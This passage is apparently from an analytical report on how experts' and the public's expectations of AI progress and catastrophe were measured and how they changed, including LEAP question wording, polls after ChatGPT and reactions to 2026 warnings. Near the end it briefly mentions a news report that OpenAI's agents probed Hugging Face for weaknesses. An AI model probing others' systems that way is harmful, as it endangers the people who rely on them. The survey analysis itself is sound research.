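- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey asked the third question, but a footnote in the report described the second, and the main text presented the results as answers to the first.

In titotal's example, a forecaster believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will choose "rapid". If it isn't, there is still a 20% chance that the panel will do so by mistake. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

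0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

The answer to the second question is therefore 36%, although the forecaster's belief about AI is still 23%.

On the third question, the best single guess also depends on how the organisers score it. Suppose the forecaster expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. LEAP penalised the square of each error, which gives large misses extra weight and makes the probability-weighted average of 36% the best answer. If the penalty had been the size of the error, the best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the two results.

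The same arithmetic can be used to work out a forecaster's belief from their answer. A forecaster who predicted a 23% share would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance if they had these expectations about the panel, but a 23% chance if they trusted the panel completely. Readers therefore can't infer from the published average what experts thought about AI.

It's also doubtful that many respondents did this arithmetic. The question filled three and a half pages, mostly with descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't repeat at the end what respondents had to predict. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

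The LEAP team asked about the panel's vote because it will provide a definite result, which lets the team reward accuracy. Nobody could objectively score a plain probability of rapid progress, since people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. Karger also argued that the question separates a person's own stubborn opinion from what that person expects other experts to conclude. Karger didn't think the criticism had any large effect on the report's results, because each of its five main findings had several pieces of evidence behind it.

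Titotal accepted that some questions should be scoreable and that the rest of the report could stand. But an answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks panellists choose at random, and the number alone doesn't show which. Titotal proposed asking directly for the chance of each scenario, then adding questions about the panel that the team could score.

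The team corrected three passages to describe the 23% as a share of the panel, but the new wording can't show how respondents understood the question.

Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. The slowest one included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and respondents had no slower option. Starting the list there might lead people to treat a good deal of progress as the minimum. The LEAP team replied that "best matching" allows people to choose the slow scenario even if they expect less progress than it describes. Some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened in 2025, so people evidently read the same description in very different ways.

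LEAP's experts expected about 72% of the panel to choose the moderate or rapid scenario. Academic economists, when later asked directly, gave such progress a 61.4% chance, which is not far below. The comparison is loose because the groups differ, but it doesn't suggest that the LEAP figure was wildly misleading. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when a rapid scenario might arrive.

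### Do the Swedish answers contradict each other?

In the 2024 Swedish survey, more respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence (33.9%) than machines that can do all types of jobs (28.4%). At least 5.5% of the sample therefore expected the first but not the second, even though a superintelligent machine could presumably do any job.

These people weren't necessarily contradicting themselves. A machine could outthink every scientist and general without being able to cut hair or comfort a dying patient. Someone might also believe that humans will always make better priests or actors.

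More Swedes expected machines that could do all jobs than uncontrollable superintelligence within 5, 10 and 15 years, and the two shares were almost equal at 20 years. Uncontrollable superintelligence had the larger share only among answers of more than 20 years, at 10.7% against 5.5%.

For the next 15 years, the Swedish answers are in the expected order. The puzzle comes entirely from the option with no upper limit, where people may have been expressing a vague feeling that AI will escape control one day. The idea of a machine escaping its makers is also more vivid and more familiar from stories than the idea of a machine that can do every job. AI researchers may have reacted similarly when they gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction through AI advances in general.

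If so, the share of Swedes who expect uncontrollable superintelligence within 10 years deserves more trust than the share who expect it ever.

### What survives a change of wording

People's ranking of threats seems more stable than the numbers they attach to them. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. It estimates that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 10% natural disasters and 9% AI. A 2023 YouGov poll that used a different method found a similar order.

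Britons could consider extinction by AI quite likely and still name three other threats first, so the 9% doesn't mean that the other 91% thought it unlikely. But AI ranks low in other question formats too. When researchers asked Americans in 2023 to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. The XPT graduates are a partial exception, since their medians for extinction by 2100 were 2% for both AI and nuclear war. People may also have moved AI up the list since 2024.

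Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' expectations for HLMI also moved closer to the present by more than the choice of format could explain. In 2023, even the researchers who received the format that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

Other opinions hardly depend on wording. Grace and colleagues gave each researcher one of two definitions of AI safety research, only one of which mentioned work on bias in AI systems. Answers didn't differ significantly between the two groups, and 70% of researchers overall wanted society to give such research higher priority.

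Differences between the public and experts are most reliable when both groups answer the same question and neither answer is close to 0% or 100%. The public's 35% and the experts' 62% for a smaller AI disaster by 2050 meet both conditions. The question's wording may have raised or lowered both figures, but it could have created the gap only if it affected the two groups differently. That is possible, but there is less reason to suspect it here than for very rare events, where people struggle to express what they mean.

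Estimates of extinction meet only the first condition. When asked for percentages, the graduates put the chance of extinction by AI at 2%, about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%. When asked for odds, the graduates answered 1 in 30 million. If the superforecasters kept to 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, when answering in odds, their estimate would be more than 100,000 times the graduates'. The format alone could therefore determine which group looks more afraid of extinction, but testing this would require asking superforecasters for odds as well.

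## How expectations changed after ChatGPT

Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers brought their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forward by 13 years, while their estimates of extinction risk stayed about the same. Americans grew more worried about AI around the same time. Nobody knows whether they also came to expect a catastrophe sooner, because pollsters did not ask the public for a date both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

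### How two polls can look like a trend

In January 2023, Monmouth University (2023) found that 55% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. In early April, YouGov (2023) found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. On a single chart, worry would appear to fall nine points in about two months, as thousands of people were signing an open letter about the dangers of AI.

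Monmouth and YouGov asked different questions. Monmouth asked whether intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", while YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race". People can worry about a threat without thinking it will end in extinction.

The pollsters also treated undecided people differently. Monmouth's telephone interviewers recorded "don't know" only when someone volunteered it, and almost nobody did. In YouGov's poll, about 13% chose none of the four levels of concern. Among those who chose one, about 53% were concerned, close to Monmouth's 55%. The apparent fall could therefore come almost entirely from how the two polls treated undecided people.

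Measuring a change in opinion requires asking similar samples the same question, in the same words, at different times. Our World in Data points out that such data on AI is rare, because most surveys capture opinion at a single moment. *What does the public think about AI*, a review by the research organisation GovAI, describes the evidence on how public sentiment is changing as mixed.

### Researchers moved their dates but not their risk estimates

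The best evidence on experts comes from Grace and colleagues, who asked AI researchers the same questions in 2022 and again about 14 months later.

| AI researchers' answers | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour by | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances, median | 5% | 5% |
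| The same, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Extinction-level outcome from loss of control, median | 10% | 10% |
| The same, mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of HLMI, mean | 14% | 9% |

The 13-year shift for HLMI is remarkable because the date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. It is easier to judge as a change in probability. A straight line between the two HLMI dates for 2022 gives about a 33% chance by 2047:

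10% + 40% × (2047 − 2029) / (2060 − 2029) ≈ 33%

In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance by that year. Their estimate had therefore risen from about one in three to one in two.

Researchers' expectations for the near future changed much less. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved by two years. Grace and colleagues also repeated questions about 32 specific tasks. On average, researchers expected AI to manage them just one year earlier than before, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later.

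The 48-year shift for full automation of labour looks far larger than the shift for HLMI, partly because the probability curve for full automation is so flat. In 2023, researchers' estimated probability rose from 10% to 50% over 79 years, or about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, raising every estimate by five points brings the 50% date forward by about ten years. But when Grace and colleagues tested the shift among respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities, they found that sampling alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 200 times.

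The survey expanded from two publication venues to six, so a change in who answered could also have moved the dates. Grace and colleagues found that the expansion had no notable effect on opinion. Researchers with an undergraduate education in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, but a rise of 20 percentage points in their share of the sample would have moved the average date by only about two years.

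Neither median estimate of an extinction-level outcome changed. But the 2022 samples were small. Only 149 people answered the question about AI advances in general, and their mean had a margin of error of about three and a half points, so the comparison could have missed a modest rise or fall. The question about the long-run effect of HLMI had larger samples, and the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

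Researchers may have come to expect a catastrophe sooner, even though they didn't consider it more likely. Suppose Henrik, the AI researcher, gives an extinction-level outcome a 5% chance and thinks it would happen within 20 years of HLMI. If he moves HLMI from 2060 to 2047, his period of danger moves from 2060–2080 to 2047–2067, but his 5% stays the same. Grace and colleagues can't confirm that real researchers reasoned this way, because 2023 was the first year they asked about extinction within a set period. Their next round, from 2024, was still unpublished in January 2026.

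### Public worry about extinction rose, fell and rose again

Monmouth University's polls compare public worry about AI over the longest period. In April 2015 and again in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Monmouth asked Americans how worried they were that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%. The 2023 poll of 805 people had a margin of error of 5.7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. But nearly eight years passed between the polls, so worry could have grown steadily or jumped in the last two months.

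Americans' general opinion of AI barely moved between the same two polls. In 2015, 42% thought AI would do society more harm than good, compared with 41% in 2023. When another company asked that question in 1987, 39% said the same. The additional worry in 2023 was specifically about humanity's survival.

YouGov has repeated its question about the end of the human race more often, but only since April 2023.

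| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The second figure is from YouGov (2023), and the third is from the trade publication MarketingProfs, which reported on YouGov's research. The last two are from YouGov (2025).

The ten-point fall by late 2024 is too large to be sampling error, since YouGov surveyed 20,810 people in April 2023 and 1,110 in the later poll. But the April figure may have been unusually high. According to YouGov, the question about extinction was the last of three, and an earlier question had mentioned the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Reading about the letter may have made some people more concerned.

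The rise from 37% to 43% in 2025 is less certain. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the margin on the difference between them is nearly six points (√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7). The six-point rise is only just large enough to rule out chance.

In early 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about "a technology" causing the end of the human race. That poll doesn't extend the series on AI, because "a technology" could also mean nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. YouGov asked about AI again in September 2026. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were worried about this, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023.

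### Unease about AI in everyday life

The clearest jump after ChatGPT was in public concern about AI's growing role in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports how many Americans felt more concerned than excited about that role in each year from 2021.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
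| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and then hardly changed for three years. Among adults under 30, however, it kept rising, and by June 2026 it was nearly as high as among the oldest group.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a dip similar to YouGov's. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Adults under 30 again changed the most, with their share rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

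Fear of job losses explains some of the recent pessimism about AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Pew Research Center, which asked about the next 20 years, found a smaller rise, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

People seem to worry about jobs in general more readily than about their own. In four YouGov polls between July 2023 and June 2025, the share of American workers concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI stayed at 34% or 35%. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

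None of these questions measures fear of catastrophe. Someone who becomes more concerned than excited about AI may be thinking of job losses, faked videos or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Pew's series therefore shows that the public became more concerned about AI in 2023, but not that people saw more danger to humanity.

### Did the public's probabilities or dates change?

A British series comes closer to measuring beliefs about extinction. YouGov (2023) asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. AI was the only cause that more people chose than 15 months earlier, though it remained well behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

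The share of Britons who thought human extinction was likely within their lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%, even as AI moved up the list of possible causes.

Their support for precautions changed far more. The share who wanted the government to make realistic plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. Nearly half of that increase came before ChatGPT's release.

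American polls that ask whether AI is likely to cause human extinction differ too much to show a trend. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought so in mid-2026. The Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025 found 53%, but it surveyed all adults and worded the question differently.

The main repeated question about dates is the Sentience Institute's, which asks Americans how many years AI will take to become sentient. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compares answers from 1,232 people in late 2021 with those from 1,169 people in April and May 2023.

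The median fell from ten years to five. The second survey came two years later, so the expected date moved from about 2031 to 2028. The change was not statistically significant.

The starting figure is also in doubt. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2021 median as five years. If that is correct, the expected date moved from about 2026 in the first survey to 2028 in the second.

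A small change to the instructions also makes the comparison harder. In 2021, respondents typed 0 if they thought AI would never be sentient and −1 if they thought it already was. In 2023, the codes were swapped. Suppose Marta, the shop manager, skimmed the instructions and typed 0 both times, meaning "now". The team would have recorded her first answer as "never" and left it out of the median, but counted her second as zero years. Her answers would have helped lower the median even though her opinion hadn't changed.

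Pauketat and colleagues found that people felt significantly more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021, and thought sentient AI was more likely to exist within 100 years. But only nine of their 93 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, so the public's beliefs about AI were more stable than one might expect after such an eventful period.

### The same people, nine months apart

Every series so far compares different groups of people, but the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel returns to the same respondents. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, they judged how much AI would affect society by 2040, on the scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8.

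| Average expected level | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters' expectations shifted about twice as much as experts' did, which halved the gap between the two groups. The public's expectations hardly changed, so the gap between the public and superforecasters doubled from 0.32 to 0.64 of a level.

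Most participants' answers changed little. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. These larger rises and falls partly cancel out in the averages.

Experts mainly became more confident that AI would matter as much as electricity, which is level 8 on the scale. The share who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Experts gave the two highest levels, 9 and 10, a combined 35% chance in 2026, up only slightly from 32% in 2025. Among superforecasters, the most common choice rose from level 7 to level 8.

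The panel began more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how ChatGPT changed people's expectations. A higher level also doesn't necessarily mean more danger.

The share of Americans who see more harm than good in AI rose by eight points between 2025 and 2026 in Gallup's polls, and the share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose by 14 points in Quinnipiac's. The members of the public LEAP surveyed, however, barely changed their view of how much AI would matter. LEAP's unusual public sample may explain some of the difference, but people can also come to dislike a technology without expecting it to be more powerful.

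Expert and public views changed over the same periods, but in only loosely related ways. In 2023, researchers shortened their timelines while the public became more uneasy. Between 2025 and 2026, forecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact while the public became more hostile to AI. No data series tracks the same belief in both groups from before ChatGPT to the present.

### Why expectations might have moved

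People who used chatbots may have found them more capable than they had expected, and so more alarming. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent AI users were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of people who didn't use AI. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all Americans.

People who use AI regularly aren't hostile to it in general, however. In June 2025, 51% of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, about twice the share among all adults. A person can find a chatbot useful and still fear what later systems might do. These comparisons can't show that using AI causes worry, since people already interested in AI may be more likely both to try it and to think about its dangers.

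News coverage is another plausible cause. Respondents to the Sentience Institute's survey reported reading and watching significantly more about AI in 2023 than in 2021. Monmouth University found that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about recent AI developments rose from 12% in 2015 to 35% in 2023. But people who had heard a lot were about as worried about humanity's survival as those who had heard little or nothing. If news coverage had caused most of the rise in worry, people who had heard a lot should have been more worried, unless the most alarming stories reached nearly everyone.

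The open letters of 2023 came too late to explain Monmouth's result. In March, two months after that poll, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. The Center for AI Safety later published a statement in which prominent scientists and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

The letters probably affected some later polls. YouGov published its British figures shortly after the second statement made headlines, and its American question in April came after a question that mentioned the first letter. But the late 2024 poll found less concern among Americans than any other poll in the series. If the letters raised public fear of extinction, much of the effect seems to have faded within two years.

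New AI systems seem to have changed researchers' expectations more than warnings did. By the time Grace and colleagues surveyed them in late 2023, researchers had seen ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several competitors, as well as both letters. Their forecasts of when capable AI would arrive had changed, but their estimates of extinction risk had not. If the warnings had persuaded them, those estimates should have risen. This is only weak evidence, because the letters may have persuaded some researchers while others were reassured by how well companies had trained chatbots to behave.

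Changes in who answers surveys can also create a false trend in public opinion. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared two American samples that took the same survey in late 2024. One came from several large survey panels and closely matched the census. The other was recruited through the "representative sample" option on Prolific, a website that many academics use to find participants.

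The answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Prolific users saw less risk in AI than the other sample did, and fewer of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI (57% compared with 66%). Switching from one source to the other between surveys could therefore have looked like a nine-point change in opinion when nobody had changed their mind. Adjusting for age, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably remove the differences. Polls that use identical wording and claim to represent the same population are therefore not always comparable.

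### The missing dates

The most important gap in the polling is when the public expects a catastrophe. Monmouth and YouGov measure worry about extinction, and Pew measures general concern, but none of them asks when a catastrophe might happen.

Public expectations of when capable AI will arrive are almost as poorly documented. The Sentience Institute first asked about AGI in mid-2023, so there is no earlier figure to compare with its median estimate of two years. The 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe provides a baseline for HLMI, and repeating its question about the next 10, 20 and 50 years would show how much expectations have changed.

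The best available baseline for expectations of catastrophe comes from college graduates surveyed alongside the 2022 tournament, before ChatGPT's release, who gave probabilities of extinction by set years. In 2026, LEAP also asked members of the public about catastrophe, but a comparison would be rough because LEAP asked about the death of a tenth of humanity, under separate assumptions of slow and rapid progress, and its public sample includes many people without degrees.

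A better test would be to recruit a new sample of graduates in the same way and ask them the 2022 questions, with the same deadlines and with answers in percentages. If graduates' probability for 2030 or 2050 had risen more than their probability for 2100, that would be the first direct evidence that ordinary people expect an AI catastrophe sooner than they did before ChatGPT.

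## Whether the public follows experts or the news

In September 2026, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. By the end of the month, a poll had found 73% of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The poll can't show whether the warning caused this concern, because it doesn't measure how many Americans were already concerned in August.

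### What each explanation predicts

If people take their expectations from experts, those expectations should shift in the same direction as expert forecasts. A week of alarming headlines shouldn't change them if the typical expert's view hasn't changed. The people who know the most about AI should also give the answers closest to the experts'.

If people take their expectations from the news, their fear should jump after a prominent warning and fade as coverage moves to other topics. People who see many stories about AI should also react more than people who see few.

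The two explanations are hard to separate because hardly anyone reads surveys of AI researchers. Marta, the shop manager, hears about experts from the news. If most experts became more worried and newspapers reported it, both explanations predict that Marta would worry more too.

Following the news differs from following experts when the news gives a skewed picture of expert opinion, which it often does. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years is more likely to make headlines than one who sees a 0.5% chance. Someone who learned about experts only from headlines would think they were more alarmed than they typically are.

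### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, 2026). He also warned against underestimating what AI can do (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026).

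Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. That night, Ali (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which Stanciuc (2026) also noted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

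Hubinger's estimate is much higher than the typical expert's. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030 and a 5% chance by 2050, assuming rapid progress. A straight line between those figures gives 2036 about 2.2%:

1% + 4% × (2036 − 2030) / (2050 − 2030) = 2.2%

Hubinger's figure is more than four times as high, and it is for everyone dying, while LEAP asked about a tenth of humanity dying. People who heard only Hubinger would have got a poor idea of what most experts think.

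Some coverage made the danger sound even nearer. Chen (2026) attributes the 10% estimate to Hubinger in the article, but the headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes it to Coxon and changes the deadline from ten years to 2030. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years means about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

The public also heard other views in the same days. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, describes a Guardian article that quoted sceptics as well as worried scientists, and a BBC interview in which Coxon gave two years as a worst case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and later called such fears a hoax.

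The public had also heard similar warnings before September. The National's *AI could kill us all* (2026) describes Coxon's post as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry. This makes it harder to find an earlier period without such warnings to compare the polls with.

### The polls that followed

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results of an online poll of 2,064 American adults that Public First conducted for Politico. Three more polls appeared by the end of the month, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

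| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | Asked 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| YouGov | Asked 18–21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
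| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

None of these questions set a deadline, so the polls can't show whether the warnings made people expect a catastrophe sooner.

It is also hard to tell from the polls whether fear rose. SmarterArticles cites the Politico poll as evidence that belief in the danger "rose on cue", and the same essay gives an earlier figure from October 2025, when 53% of Americans told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Whether belief rose after that depends on which Politico answers count as "likely". In that poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, which is ten points higher, but a moderate risk isn't the same as a likely event. If only "almost certain" and "significant" count, the figure is 37%, a fall of 16 points.

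The earlier poll question most similar to Quinnipiac's is from Monmouth University in January 2023, when 55% were worried, including 25% who were very worried. In Quinnipiac's poll, those figures were 73% and 38%. The wording is similar enough that some of the increase is probably real, but the polls are more than three and a half years apart, so worry could have risen long before Coxon resigned.

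There seems to be no clean comparison of public opinion on extinction before and after the most widely reported warnings of 2026. The nearest substitute is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, asked in both March and September. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which Quinnipiac called "little changed" from March. The March release, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good. Opinion on this question therefore became more negative before March and then held steady through the warnings.

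That result is only weak evidence against a simple version of the news explanation. Someone can decide that AI may kill everybody one day without changing their mind about whether it is useful at work. Fear might also have jumped in the second week of September and faded by the time Quinnipiac's interviewers called, as the news explanation predicts.

Other evidence points to rising concern. YouGov describes American concern about AI in its September poll as "rising quickly", and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports the same trend in Britain after the September warnings. Both are about AI's effects in general. A later YouGov report, *Britons are concerned about AI*, found that people were especially concerned about privacy and trust, which have little to do with extinction, and that half of Britons were using AI every week.

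Even a sharp rise would not prove that warnings caused it, because the news in September also covered what AI systems had already done. On the day of the Politico poll, the Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. A person who became more worried that week may have been reacting to the hacking rather than the resignation.

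The public's main worry in September also differed from the one in the headlines. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. If the public had simply absorbed Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings, more people would probably have chosen the agents.

### Whether people believed the warnings

A warning can change opinion only if people believe it. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders were sincere when they warned that the technology could kill humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

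These results are compatible, since Marta may believe that Amodei is honestly afraid of AI and still not trust him to run a company that builds it. But they are some evidence against the idea that people copy experts' estimates, at least when the experts work for AI companies. Coxon may have been more convincing because he had given up his job, although none of the polls tested this.

Political loyalty also seems to matter. YouGov found that since 2023, worry about AI ending humanity has risen sharply among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives. Both groups had access to the same expert surveys, and the most famous warnings reached both. If experts or prominent warnings were the main influence, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless they trust experts less or follow different news.

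A third possibility is that many people follow politicians they like, though the parties were closer in the Politico poll than this would suggest. President Trump played down the danger, while the Democratic-aligned senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. Seventy per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, so Trump evidently hadn't reassured most of his own voters. Landymore (2026) adds in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the two groups were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain.

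### An hour of argument at Harvard

Polls can't isolate the effect of a warning, but researchers can question people just before and just after they hear one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an attempt to do this at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the idea that AI trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

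Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an extinction-level outcome by choosing one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each range.

The average moved much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people moved up and six moved down. With such wide ranges, a few people crossing a boundary can shift the median by 20 points.

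| How much people had heard of the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who were new to the argument changed their views most. If that is true of the public in general, each new warning should have less effect than the one before, because fewer people will be hearing the argument for the first time. This might explain why Quinnipiac found so little change in September. The apparent reversal among experts is very weak evidence, since it comes from two people.

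The levels are a poor guide to public opinion because the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Among Harvard undergraduates asked the same question in 2024, about 40% agreed.

The survey also told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". That makes each answer conditional. Suppose Marta had attended and thought the chance of disaster was 50% if nobody restrained the companies, but 5% if governments stepped in, and gave governments a 60% chance of stepping in. Marta's overall estimate would be:

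0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%

But the survey would have recorded 50%. The instruction was the same both times, so it can't explain the increase. It does mean that the final median shouldn't be read as a 70% chance that AI will in fact destroy or disempower humanity.

The increase itself is also uncertain. The study had no comparison group that spent an hour on another subject, and one of its co-authors, Soares, wanted to persuade the audience. Some people may have raised their answers because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear, though the survey was anonymous. Nobody surveyed them again a month later, so the effect may have lasted only a few days.

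The short written warnings in Field's 2025 experiment, by contrast, barely changed opinions. The results needn't conflict, because Field's participants were mostly academic researchers who spent a few minutes reading, while the Harvard audience was eager to hear the argument and had an hour to question it. Most people who come across a warning in the news are probably more like Field's readers, in that they see it only briefly.

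### Whether knowledge brings people closer to experts

If the public follows experts, people who know more about AI should think more like them. The 2024 Swedish survey offers some support for this, as greater self-rated knowledge was weakly correlated (0.14) with later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence. Most respondents gave dates earlier than the AI researchers' date for even high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so later dates were probably closer to the researchers' view.

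But part of this link may come from age. Fors Connolly and colleagues found that older people rated their knowledge lower (−0.314) and also expected superintelligence sooner (−0.190). The standard formula for removing the influence of a third factor gives:

(0.144 − (−0.314) × (−0.190)) / √[(1 − 0.314²) × (1 − 0.190²)] ≈ 0.09

Only about 318 people gave a date, and with so few, a correlation of 0.09 could easily be due to chance. The calculation is rough because the correlation between age and knowledge appears to cover the whole sample, while the other two cover only those who gave dates. Even so, it leaves little of an already small effect.

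The other Swedish results also give little support to the expert explanation. Self-rated knowledge had no significant link with the dates people gave for any of the other five developments, including machines that can do every job (0.02). Education had no link with the dates for any of the six. Fors Connolly and colleagues had expected knowledge to matter more for dates than for whether people thought something would happen at all, but found little sign of this.

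Self-rated knowledge may also measure confidence more than knowledge. Someone who has watched many videos about runaway AI may rate their knowledge "very good", while an engineer who knows how much is uncertain rates theirs "good". The question would then partly measure media exposure, which is supposed to be the alternative explanation.

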